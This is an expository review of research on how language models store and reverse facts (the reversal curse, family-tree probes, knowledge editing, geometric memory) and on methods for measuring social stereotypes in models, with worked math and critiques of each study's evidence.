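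Kim and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can fit the training text either by memorising each fact separately or by learning how the facts are related. Training error alone doesn't favour either one, but weight decay favours learning the relations, presumably because a few rules that apply to every family need less total weight than thousands of separate facts. This explains why weak decay failed, but not why the same decay had different results with different seeds. Perhaps the starting parameters determine whether training settles into memorisation before the model learns the rules.

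Models also need enough varied examples of a rule. Zhu and colleagues gave their models prompts about people who were not in the training text, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of…". After training on 10,000 sets of invented facts, a model completed 13.5% of these prompts correctly if the text presented each set in one way, and 95% if it presented each set in ten. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have succeeded partly by copying, because only two names appear in the prompt.

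These models still did badly when they had to recall a fact in reverse, as naming Dalton's father requires. This result may not conflict with the family study, because Zhu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, and all of Kim and colleagues' models with decay that weak also failed.

The family test was also easier than the original experiment in one way. Berglund and colleagues put each fact in its own document, whereas Kim and colleagues put all of a family's facts in one document and made 1,000 copies with the sentences in different orders. Dalton's name therefore often came before Jacob's, so the models were trained to predict Jacob's name after Dalton's, even though no sentence said that Jacob was Dalton's father.

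### What the probes found

Kim and colleagues studied two models closely, one that got less than 40% of the missing parents right and one that got more than 98%. They applied three of the probes described earlier to each layer, fitting the linear map to ten examples per relation and the other two probes to the facts of 125 families. They tested all three on 125 different families. All of these families were complete, so the probes were never used on anyone whose parents were missing from the training text.

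A probe could be right a third of the time without any information about who is related to whom. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last names, and each family has three husbands, for example. A probe that detected only the family and the role of husband would narrow the answer to three people.

| Probe | Model that inferred the parents | Model that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Near or below one third | Low, often near one third |
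| Translation | Near or below one third on average, but high for husband and wife | Low, often near one third |
| Bilinear | Above 95% at its best, in layers 6 to 9 of 12 | Low, often near one third |

Kim and colleagues call husband and wife a symmetric relation but, as noted earlier, they are inverses.

The failing model could name every husband in the training text, yet none of the probes could reliably find them. The model may have looked up the husband only after reading both the woman's name and the word "husband". In that case, the hidden state for her name wouldn't need to contain anything about him. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a fact.

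A few of the other models that failed on the missing parents had accurate linear maps for some relations, while the successful models did not. This makes sense if a linear map detects an association from the subject to the object, which is all that one-way recall needs. So an accurate linear map is not evidence that a model can infer the reverse of a fact.

The bilinear probe has about 800,000 weights per relation, and the 125 families contain only 375 examples of a husband, so the probe might have produced the structure by itself. This is somewhat less likely because the same probe with the same labels did badly on the failing model. The probe also had to work for new families, so it couldn't succeed by memorising couples. A control with random labels would still have been useful.

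I think the one-third baseline is too low, though, because all the families have the same tree. A probe that also detected each person's generation would always get the middle generation's only husband right, and it would have a one-in-two chance with each grandfather. That averages two thirds, and the same calculation gives two thirds for the other seven relations. The bilinear probe's peak is well above two thirds, but the probe could reach it by also detecting which side of the family a person comes from.

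The model may have learned a single family tree with ten places and worked out which person fills each. To find Dalton's father, it would look for the member of the Scott Wall family in the right place. A bilinear probe could easily read this by checking whether two people belong to the same family and looking up their places in a ten-by-ten table for each relation. This is similar to the problem with "robin" and "bird", where a probe could get the order right from a property of each word.

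A model that knows everyone's place in a family tree has learned much more than to associate ten names with one another. But it could do so without knowing that "father of" and "son of" are related in any other kind of family. Researchers could test whether it knows this by using families that have a third child or in which someone has remarried.

A model may not compute relations in the same way as the probe that detects them. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that computes relations mainly by adding a vector, but a bilinear probe still reached 81.1% accuracy on the model's embeddings.

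### Inverses and combined relations

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the bilinear probes for different relations were consistent with each other. In the transpose test described earlier, the transposed grid for "husband" found wives in the successful model, with the highest accuracy in the same middle layers. The transposed grids for "wife", "brother" and "sister" worked too. The "brother" and "sister" results depend on every pair of siblings in the invented families being a boy and a girl, because in real families the inverse of "sister" is sometimes "sister".

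For the reason given earlier, the transpose test may add very little to the results for the separate probes. It also left out parents and children, the relations on which the models had differed.

The test of combined relations is more informative. In these families, a child's father is the husband of the child's mother. If the probes capture this, multiplying the grids for "mother" and "husband" should give a grid that works for "father".

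To see why, imagine a single family with a child $c$, a mother $m$ and a father $f$, whose hidden states have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A grid that gives a score of 1 to the child and mother, and 0 to every other pair, is $c\,m^\top$. The grid for the mother and her husband is $m f^\top$. Then

$$M_{\text{mother}} M_{\text{husband}} = (c\,m^\top)(m f^\top) = c\,(m^\top m)\,f^\top = c f^\top$$

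because $m^\top m = 1$. The mother has dropped out, and the new grid gives a score of 1 to the child and father. (Kim and colleagues write the two grids in the opposite order.)

This works only if the part of the mother's hidden state that identifies her as someone's mother matches the part that identifies her as someone's wife. If the two parts were unrelated, the product of the two probes would be useless even if each probe were accurate. The products for fathers, mothers, sons and daughters were all accurate in the successful model, and all did badly in the failing one.

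The successful model seems to have represented each person in a way that worked across several relations. But the result doesn't rule out the single family tree, because going from a child's place in the tree to the mother's and then to her husband's would lead to the right place in every family.

### Changing one fact

If a model uses its representation of a marriage to answer other questions, changing that representation should change those answers too. Kim and colleagues tested this by editing 50 facts in each model, one at a time. Each edit replaced a woman's husband with someone else who had the same family name. They trained the model on the new fact alone and allowed only part of one layer to change, then repeated this for each of the 12 layers.

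They then asked about facts that should follow from the change. If Emily's husband is now someone else, that person's wife should be Emily, and he should be the father of her children. They also checked that unrelated facts, such as who was whose brother, stayed the same.

Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. In the models that had inferred the missing parents, the change spread to most of the related facts, and unrelated facts were more likely to stay unchanged. In the others, the change hardly spread. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe predicted how far an edit would spread, with an $R^2$ of 0.939, where 1 would be a perfect linear prediction.

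That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models mostly fell into two groups, those that could infer the parents and those that couldn't, and anything that separates two such groups will produce a high correlation. Accuracy on the missing parents might have predicted the spread of edits just as well. Kim and colleagues also didn't disrupt the bilinear structure to see whether edits would stop spreading. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the probe worked best. Kim and colleagues suggest that a change has to happen while the representation is still forming.

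Edits can also spread for reasons unrelated to logic. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares the vectors a model uses to look up different facts at the edited layer. The closer two of these vectors are, the more likely an edit to one fact is to affect the other, even if the second fact should have stayed the same or changed differently. Unrelated facts stayed the same in the successful models, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if those facts had equally close vectors.

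The edits also show how artificial these families are. The study counted it as a success when a model inferred that a woman's new husband was the father of her existing children, but an ordinary language model would be wrong to infer this about a real family.

### Finding a path from memory

The family study suggests that a model can store facts in a form that supports further inferences. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from a different task. They argue that purely associative memory can't explain their results.

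The task is like learning a railway network with many separate lines running from one central station. The model memorises which stations are next to each other and practises finding routes to the ends of some lines. In the test, it gets the last station on a line it hasn't practised and has to give the route from the centre. The first stop is the hard part because the model has to choose the right line immediately, whereas after that it only needs to follow the line.

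In the associative picture, the model stores a table of neighbouring stations. Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors for two stations. The score for going from $u$ to $v$ is

$$u^\top W v$$

where $W$ contains an entry $u v^\top$ for every pair the model has learned. The vectors themselves are arbitrary and nearly at right angles, so they carry no information about the network. To find the first stop, the model would have to look up the previous station again and again, up to ten times, without writing anything down.

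Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that models could learn this task if their vectors were allowed to change during training. The models learned it on networks of up to 50,000 stations, with accuracy as high as 100% on new lines. The researchers argue that the task should be extremely hard to learn, because training scores only the model's first stop. A procedure with nine correct steps out of ten therefore gets no more credit than one with none, and the number of possible procedures grows exponentially with the length of the line. Models with fixed vectors did fail.

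Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by noting that the vectors for stations on the same line ended up close together. The model could therefore find the right first stop in one step by choosing the one whose vector was closest to the destination's. This happened even when they trained the model only on neighbouring stations and never on routes. They call this a geometric memory, and in its simplest form the score is the dot product $u \cdot v$.

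The model had enough capacity to store the neighbours in a table. With fixed vectors, the same kind of model could store a small network's neighbours that way, and did so within two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement. Removing weight decay didn't prevent the geometric arrangement. The paper's title states that it is unclear why models end up with this arrangement. Weight decay seemed essential in the family study, but models there had to reverse facts, whereas the railway models usually saw each pair of neighbours in both orders.

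The two formulas also help explain the reversal curse. Suppose $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and the table contains only the entry $u v^\top$. Then

$$u^\top (u v^\top) v = 1 \qquad v^\top (u v^\top) u = (u \cdot v)^2 \approx 0$$

So learning to go from $u$ to $v$ barely helps a model go from $v$ to $u$. A geometric memory would work equally well in both directions, because $u \cdot v = v \cdot u$. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that for large networks they had to train on both orders to avoid the reversal curse. This suggests that their models still relied partly on a table, which fits their view that the two kinds of memory are mixed.

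The paper uses "associative" more narrowly than philosophers do. Its associative memory contains only pairs that occurred together in training, and it can work in one direction but not the other. A geometric memory is closer to association in the philosophers' sense, because one station brings up another more or less strongly, the strength is the same in both directions, and the link contains no claim about either station. The results are therefore good evidence against a simple table of pairs, but not against association in the philosophers' sense.

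The table and the bilinear probe have the same formula, so a bilinear score alone doesn't distinguish a list of memorised pairs from something more general. The better evidence in the family study is that the same grid worked for new families and that the grids could be combined.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric memory makes editing harder, because changing one fact can disturb others. Kim and colleagues found that structure made edits more consistent. Both could be right, since the same connections that spread an edit to the facts it implies could also spread it to facts that should stay the same.

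### Why this falls short of belief

The successful family models did more than associate people with one another. If JACOB and DALTON were merely associated, each name would bring up the other, but this wouldn't determine which of them was the father. These models assigned the right roles, named parents they had never read about, and changed several answers after an edit to one fact. Using a proposition as a claim partly consists of drawing consequences from it.

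But these experiments don't show that the models represented the facts as true. Their training text contained no false statements, denials or suppositions. A model trained on the family trees in a fantasy novel could develop the same structure and make the same inferences. To see whether a model treats "Jacob is Dalton's father" as a claim, researchers would need to test what changes when the text denies it or presents it as part of a story.

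These models also may not have stored each marriage as a single fact. A model could answer correctly about either spouse because it has a separate entry for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of this in models that had overcome the reversal curse.

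## Testing whether a fact and its reverse are stored together

Suppose a model can name a film when asked about its director, and the director when asked about the film. It may have stored one fact that it can reach from either name, or two separate entries, as a library catalogue might list a book under both its author and its title. The model would give the same answers either way, but if it has two entries, correcting an error in one would leave the other wrong.

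Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that their models store a fact and its reverse as two entries. Their experiments show convincingly that these models need training in both directions, but their evidence about storage is weaker because their probe would miss some simple ways of linking a fact to its reverse.

### The datasets and training methods

The researchers used four datasets. In each, the models see some facts in both orders, which can teach them how a relation reverses, but they see the test facts in only one order.

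| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Of the 20,000 facts, 200 appear in one order only |
| Nonsense Entities | 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The training text also reverses 40% of the sentences |
| Fictional Celebrity | Invented people and descriptions from the original reversal experiment |
| Semantic Structure | A hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals |

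Simple Reversal comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to old experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water there, but ran straight to them when they later returned hungry or thirsty. Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly fail to learn in this way, and treat the reversal curse as one example of this failure.

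Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Next-token prediction is the usual method for chatbots.
- Masked training, the method behind BERT, has the model fill in blanks.
- The combined method puts a copy with blanks before the complete sentence, as in "___ are more dangerous than glon. Femp are more dangerous than glon." The model predicts the complete sentence from left to right, so it has to work out "femp" from "glon".

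They trained models from scratch on Simple Reversal. For the other datasets, they used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, for masked training and versions of Gemma-3 4B for the other two methods. A difference between masked training and the combined method on those datasets could therefore come from the model instead of the method.

### Practice in both directions

Call the entity that comes first in the training sentence the source, and the other one the target. A reversed question gives the target and asks for the source. Models trained only on next-token prediction got almost none of these questions right. The other two methods did much better, but only if training sometimes hid the source:

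| Dataset | Masked training | Combined method | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Because the source was always visible, a masked model never had to predict it. A model trained by the combined method had to write the source, but could copy it from the first version of the sentence. Neither model had to work out "femp" from "glon", and neither learned to do so.

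Seeing one name next to another was also not enough for a model to learn to produce it in the original direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model without ever hiding the target, it got 0% of ordinary forward questions right. It had seen "glon" in every training sentence, but couldn't complete "femp are more dangerous than…".

Probability theory gives one way of describing the problem. For two names $A$ and $B$,

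$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

A model that had learned how likely the two names are to occur together could therefore predict either name from the other. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) attributes the reversal curse to models learning only one of these decompositions. The results above suggest that even masked training teaches a model only the directions it practises.

We would expect this if models store two entries, but a model with one entry might also need training to retrieve it in the reverse direction. One result is slight evidence against fully separate entries. On Simple Reversal, masked models succeeded reliably only when training hid both the source and the target. If the entries were independent, training to predict the target shouldn't have helped the models predict the source.

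The second entry also can't be just a memorised sentence. The model is trained on "___ are more dangerous than glon" but might be tested with "glon are less dangerous than…", so it has to apply what it learned in one wording to the other. The models that succeeded also did not name FEMP when the prompt swapped the roles, so each entry seems to include some information about which creature is more dangerous.

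### Measuring the distance between a fact and its reverse

To study storage more directly, Coda-Forno and colleagues looked at the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after the attention step in every layer. Researchers often compare these blocks to a memory. The first half of a block compares the hidden state with many learned patterns and produces a list of numbers showing how strongly each pattern matches. The second half uses this list to determine what information to add to the hidden state. The list works like a lookup key, and the retrieved information is the value.

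The researchers recorded these keys at the point where the model has to produce the missing name. They calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the key for a fact and the key for its reverse. They also measured the distance to the keys for facts with the same source and for unrelated facts, and averaged the results over 20 facts at each layer.

The key for the reversed fact was far from the key for the original. In the masked model, it was about as far away as the key for an unrelated fact. The researchers considered this inconsistent with a single representation that ignores direction.

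But the keys could be far apart even if the model had stored only one fact, because the two prompts differ in their starting name, relation word and answer. The model has to complete "femp are more dangerous than" with "glon", and "glon are less dangerous than" with "femp". The distances compare only the keys, so they don't show whether both keys lead to the same stored fact.

Twenty facts are also too few to detect a weak connection. If the distance typically varied by 0.1 from fact to fact, the average would be uncertain by about $0.1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.02$, so a reverse key only 0.01 closer than an unrelated one would be very hard to notice.

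### The difference-vector probe

Coda-Forno and colleagues recognised that a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be connected in a consistent way. They tested for this by subtracting one representation from the other. If $f$ represents a fact, $r$ its reverse and $g$ some other fact, the two differences are

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = f - r \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = f - g$$

They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. They reasoned that if its accuracy was no better than 50%, the representations contained no simple operation for reversing a fact, and a separate entry for the reversed fact would be the more natural explanation.

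For the combined method, the probe couldn't tell reverses from unrelated facts or from facts with the same relation. For the masked model, it mainly failed to tell reverses from other facts with the same source.

The paper seems inconsistent about which method groups facts by source more strongly. It names the combined method when discussing distances, but masked training when discussing the probe and in the conclusion. The caption for the probe results also fits masked training, while the caption for the distances is inconclusive. Distances measure grouping more directly, because a probe can confuse reverses with same-source facts even if those facts are far apart. The combined method therefore seems the better-supported answer, though either answer has little effect on the argument for two entries.

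### How a rotation would fool the probe

The larger problem is that a difference-vector probe relies on the offset $f - r$ being similar for every fact. A model could reverse facts by a consistent rule that produces a different offset for each one.

Imagine that representations have only two numbers and that reversing a fact rotates its representation by 90 degrees. In this table, the comparison fact is the one that lies 90 degrees in the opposite direction:

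| Fact $f$ | Reverse $r$ | $f - r$ | Comparison $g$ | $f - g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |

The differences in the third column average to zero, so there is no constant offset to find. The fifth column also contains exactly the same four vectors as the third. No classifier could tell the two columns apart from the differences alone, whether or not it was linear. But one linear map turns every fact into its reverse:

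$$r = Wf \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probe fails because subtraction discards the fact's own vector. A difference of (1, 1) indicates a reverse if the fact is (0, 1), but a comparison fact if it is (1, 0). Cosine distance would also miss the rotation, because each fact is at a distance of 1 from its reverse, the same as the distance between two unrelated vectors at right angles.

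Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to linear structure and that a nonlinear rule could still connect the two directions. This caveat is too narrow, because a rotation, which is linear, could also connect them.

A successful probe would also have been hard to interpret. If forward prompts use "more" and reversed prompts use "less", this wording alone might produce a constant offset, which the probe could detect even if the model had stored the two directions separately.

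### Testing a map on new facts

A better test is to look for the map itself. Researchers could do this in four steps:

1. They collect the representations of many facts that the model can answer in both directions, and divide them into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, they fit a map from each fact $f_i$ to its reverse $r_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert W f_i + c - r_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

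3. They use the map to predict the reverse of each test fact.
4. They check whether the prediction is closer to the correct reverse than to the reverses of the other test facts. With 200 test facts, guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

In the rotation example, the first two facts are enough to determine $W$ (without the penalty, and with $c$ set to zero). The map then correctly predicts the reverses of the other two.

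The separate test set is essential, because a map between lists of thousands of numbers can fit 20 facts perfectly even if they are paired with random reverses. The penalty $\lambda$ on large weights limits this overfitting, and shuffled pairs can serve as a control task. Simple Reversal should provide plenty of data, since models train on 19,800 of its facts in both orders.

The test facts should also involve new entities. Each entity in Simple Reversal appears in many facts, so a map could memorise how each entity's representation changes when the entity moves from the question to the answer.

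If the map worked for new facts and new entities, the two directions would have a systematic connection that the difference-vector probe missed. But the model could still have stored them separately, because both representations might contain the names in the question and the answer, and the map might only swap them. To find out whether the model stores the fact once or twice, researchers need to change one direction and check whether the other changes too.

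### Editing one direction

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two language models that learn by filling in blanks. They changed weights in the early feed-forward blocks so that a model would give a new answer about a subject. They then asked reversed questions about the new fact:

| Edit | LLaDA-8B, reversed questions | Dream-7B, reversed questions |
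|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, fitted to many partly hidden versions of the sentence | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit worked about 95% of the time on the original prompt but had essentially no effect on reversed questions. Changing the answers to those required a second edit.

They trace this to how the models look up facts. The first layer's attention copies information about the relation into the hidden state of whichever name is visible, and the next few layers use this combined state to look up the fact. A question that names the director therefore uses a different key from one that names the film. In LLaDA-8B, reversed questions activated a forward edit at only 0.08 of full strength, compared with 0.56 once the model also had a reverse edit.

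This is better evidence for separate lookups than the distances are, because it shows what happens when a model's weights change. It still does not settle how the model stored the original fact, because the method adds a new value for a particular key. A question that uses a different key will hardly be affected, even if both keys originally led to the same record. The two directions may also not be completely isolated, since the forward edit improved accuracy on a second kind of reversed test, in which the models judge statements, by 8.3 points in LLaDA-8B and 14.0 in Dream-7B.

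*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* uses "forward" and "reverse" for the positions of the words. Its two prompts, "___ is B" and "B is ___", both give $B$ and ask for $A$. So although it seems to conclude that forward and reversed questions draw on shared storage, this may not contradict the conclusion above.

In the one-layer model that the paper analyses, seeing $B$ raises the score for $A$ by

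$$\alpha\, Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly $B$ supports $A$, and $\alpha$ is how much attention the blank pays to $B$. Moving the blank changes $\alpha$ but not $Y_{A,B}$, so both prompts use the same stored number. Going from $A$ to $B$ uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$. The analysis therefore fits the idea of two entries, and it also explains why hiding the source matters. Training increases $Y_{A,B}$ when the model has to predict $A$ from $B$, and the model never does this if $A$ is always visible.

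A one-layer model trained in this way on ten-token sequences answered 99.3% of questions correctly in the trained order and 43.1% in the reverse order, where a next-token model got 0%. The paper also reports that LLaDA got better at reversed questions after fine-tuning on forward sentences alone. Guo and colleagues may have found no such improvement because their forward edit hid only the object, so the model never practised predicting the subject. However, *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion language model, which also learns by filling in blanks, did extremely badly on direct reversals.

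The stored number $Y_{A,B}$ looks much more like an association than a belief, because it links GLON to FEMP without indicating which is more dangerous. The models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested distinguished the two roles, so they must have learned something that this simple model lacks.

### Why the family models gave a different result

In the successful models from the family study by Kim and colleagues, editing a marriage fact in one direction usually changed the reverse fact too. This was not usually the case in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

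One likely reason is that the same few rules covered every family in the training data, and strong weight decay probably favoured learning those rules over storing separate entries. In Simple Reversal, a fact seems to imply little besides its own reverse, so connecting the two helps a model less.

The family models also had indirect practice in both directions, because the shuffled training text often put a child's name before the father's. The study therefore doesn't show that a model can reverse facts without the kind of practice that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary.

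The two studies also tested different things. The bilinear probe compares the hidden states of two names, so it doesn't require the model to have a single representation of the fact. The difference-vector probe compares the model's hidden states just before it answers two questions. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Constant offsets worked badly for most relations even in the successful family model, so a probe limited to offsets would have missed most of the structure there.

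Researchers could separate these explanations by running the bilinear probe, the map test and one-way edits on both kinds of model. If the bilinear probe and the map test also succeed on the models trained on isolated facts, the original probes were probably too limited. If both tests fail on those models, and edits spread only in the family models, the training data is the more likely explanation.

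## Testing social stereotypes

A stereotype is about a group rather than particular people, and it rarely specifies how many members of the group it covers. A language model that links WOMAN with HOME might merely associate the two concepts, or it might represent a claim, such as that most women work at home or that women ought to. Measuring how strongly the model links WOMAN with HOME can't distinguish these possibilities.

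Nurses are a more useful example, because reversing the concepts changes whether the claim is true. In many countries most nurses are women, but there is no country where most women are nurses. A bare association between NURSE and WOMAN gives a model no reason to accept the first claim and reject the second. None of the main methods for detecting stereotypes in language models could have distinguished these two claims, though a test based on real employment figures might.

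### Measuring stereotypes by similarity

Psychologists have long measured stereotypes with the Implicit Association Test. As Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, people typically sort words faster when "men" shares a response key with "career" than when it shares one with "home". In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted this into the word-embedding association test, which uses cosine similarity instead of speed. If $A$ is a set of words about home and $B$ a set of words about work, the score for a word $w$ is

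$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive score means that the word is closer to home than to work. Here is an example with invented similarities:

| | home | family | office | salary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 |
| man | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10 |

The scores differ by 0.40, which would count as a stereotype. Now suppose we start from the other end and ask whether each attribute is closer to "woman" or "man". "Home" and "family" are both 0.2 closer to "woman", and "office" and "salary" are both 0.2 closer to "man", so the difference is again 0.40. The two results have to match, because cosine similarity is symmetric. Write $WH$ for the average similarity between the words for women and those for home, and so on. Then

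$$(WH - WO) - (MH - MO) = (WH - MH) - (WO - MO)$$

The full test also divides by how much the scores vary from word to word, so the two results can differ, but only because one set of words is more varied than the other. The test therefore gives the same evidence for "most nurses are women" as for "most women are nurses".

A more recent method describes its results as asymmetric, which could be mistaken for an effect of order. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, derive a vector for each concept from a model's activations and calculate

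$$\left| \cos(\text{doctor}, \text{male}) - \cos(\text{doctor}, \text{female}) \right|$$

This method measures the asymmetry between male and female, not between two orders of the same pair, so it can't distinguish the two claims about nurses either. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also doesn't show which gender is closer to DOCTOR.

### Ranking words on a scale

Chatbots often refuse to answer questions such as whether one ethnic group is more positive than another. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, tried to read the answer from hidden states instead. They used a Bradley-Terry probe, which is based on a 1952 method for turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking:

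$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot (h_x - h_y)\right)$$

This is the linear probe on a difference discussed earlier, so it gives each word a position on a single scale.

The probe was first trained on harmless questions about which of two things is more positive. Each pair was a moral and an immoral action, a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion, or a larger and a smaller number. For seven of the 13 models, the labels were the model's own answers. On held-out pairs, the probe was on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the word-embedding association test. The gap was 7.9 points for numbers, which don't divide into two fixed sets, since six is larger than one but smaller than ten.

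They then applied the trained probe to countries, political ideologies, religions and jobs. European countries beat African ones in 65.6% of comparisons in Mistral 7B, and won most comparisons in 10 of the 13 models. Not every result matched a familiar stereotype. In 10 models, job titles with "female" in front, such as "female CEO", won most comparisons with those with "male" in front. The training text also affected the results. Left-wing ideologies won 71.3% of comparisons with right-wing ones in GPT-J, but only 44.7% in a version trained further on a far-right message board.

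These win rates are hard to interpret because the probe ranks one word above the other in every pair, even an unrelated pair such as THURSDAY and GRAVEL. Two arbitrary groups of words would rarely come out at exactly 50%. The number of comparisons can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 7,866 pairs come from only 195 countries, 57 Eastern and 138 Western.

The probe ranks two groups against each other, such as Europe above Africa, but doesn't test how a group is related to a trait. Suppose researchers retrained it to pick the more female of two occupations, and it ranked NURSE above FARMER. That ranking would be correct even if only 10% of nurses and 5% of farmers were women. It therefore couldn't establish that most nurses are women, let alone distinguish this from the claim that most women are nurses.

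### Biased answers from models that reject stereotypes

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at what models write instead of at their hidden states. GPT-4 seemed almost unbiased on standard tests. When a question invited a stereotype but didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two less direct tests covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The other models were GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Llama, all now several generations old.

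In the first test, the model sees a list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "boy" and "girl":

| | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| boy | 5 | 2 |
| girl | 2 | 5 |

The bias score is the share of the boy's subjects that are sciences, plus the share of the girl's that are humanities, minus 1. Here it is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. The score ranges from −1, when every choice goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every choice follows it. In another example, GPT-4 scored 1 by giving all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black".

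This score seems to have a direction, since it uses the share of the boy's subjects that are sciences and not the share of the sciences that went to the boy. The two shares are related in the same way as the share of women who are nurses and the share of nurses who are women. But if we call the four numbers in the table $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading along the rows, the two versions of the score are

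$$\frac{ad - bc}{(a+b)(c+d)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{ad - bc}{(a+c)(b+d)}$$

They differ only in the row and column totals, which show how often the model used each label and how many words of each kind were on the list. Choosing between them therefore can't show whether the model represents a claim in one order.

In the second test, the model makes a decision. For example, it writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

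Across all the models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. They report $t$ statistics of 76.39 for word associations and 36.25 for decisions, which are large partly because there were tens of thousands of responses. Dividing each statistic by the square root of the number of responses gives an average bias of about 0.42 standard deviations for associations and 0.22 for decisions. By convention, the first effect is small to moderate and the second is small. Race showed the strongest bias in both tests.

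GPT-4's associations also predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But in this analysis GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, with the word pairings first, so its decisions may just have continued the pattern.

GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it nearly always said yes. This is some evidence that GPT-4 doesn't believe women are unsuited to science. But a model could associate science with men, or believe that more men than women study it, and still approve of a particular woman studying it. Either the association or the belief could lead the model to choose the boy when it has to assign science to a boy or a girl.

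The claims about nurses raise the same problem, because neither test could have shown why a model pairs "nurse" with Emily instead of John. The model might associate nurses with women, represent the true claim that most nurses are women, or represent the false claim that most women are nurses.

### Whether "black" refers to a race

Some of the racial bias might not involve the concept of race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. They asked each version directly whether it agreed with links between "black" and negative words, guilt or weapons. They also asked each version to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would choose "black" for the negative word half the time.

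| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a biased answer when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment reduced the bias in direct answers but increased it in the pairings, apparently because the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours unless something indicated race. Its rate of biased pairings hardly changed, at 93.6%, when the prompt specified that the words were colours, but fell to 38.5% when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead.

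Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at hidden states in the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. They ran the model on a pairing prompt and saved its hidden states for "black" and "white" at each layer.
2. They then ran it on a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and replaced the masked word's hidden state with one of the saved ones.
3. They measured how much this raised or lowered the probability of each answer, averaged the changes over the layers, and subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color".

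A positive result means that the hidden state pushed the model towards colour. In the aligned model, the pairing prompts gave 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 for prompts that specified colours, while names gave −0.345. In the unaligned model, the pairing prompts gave −0.022, so the hidden states had little effect either way. Alignment therefore seems to have made the model less likely to represent race when the prompt was ambiguous. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training isn't triggered when race isn't represented.

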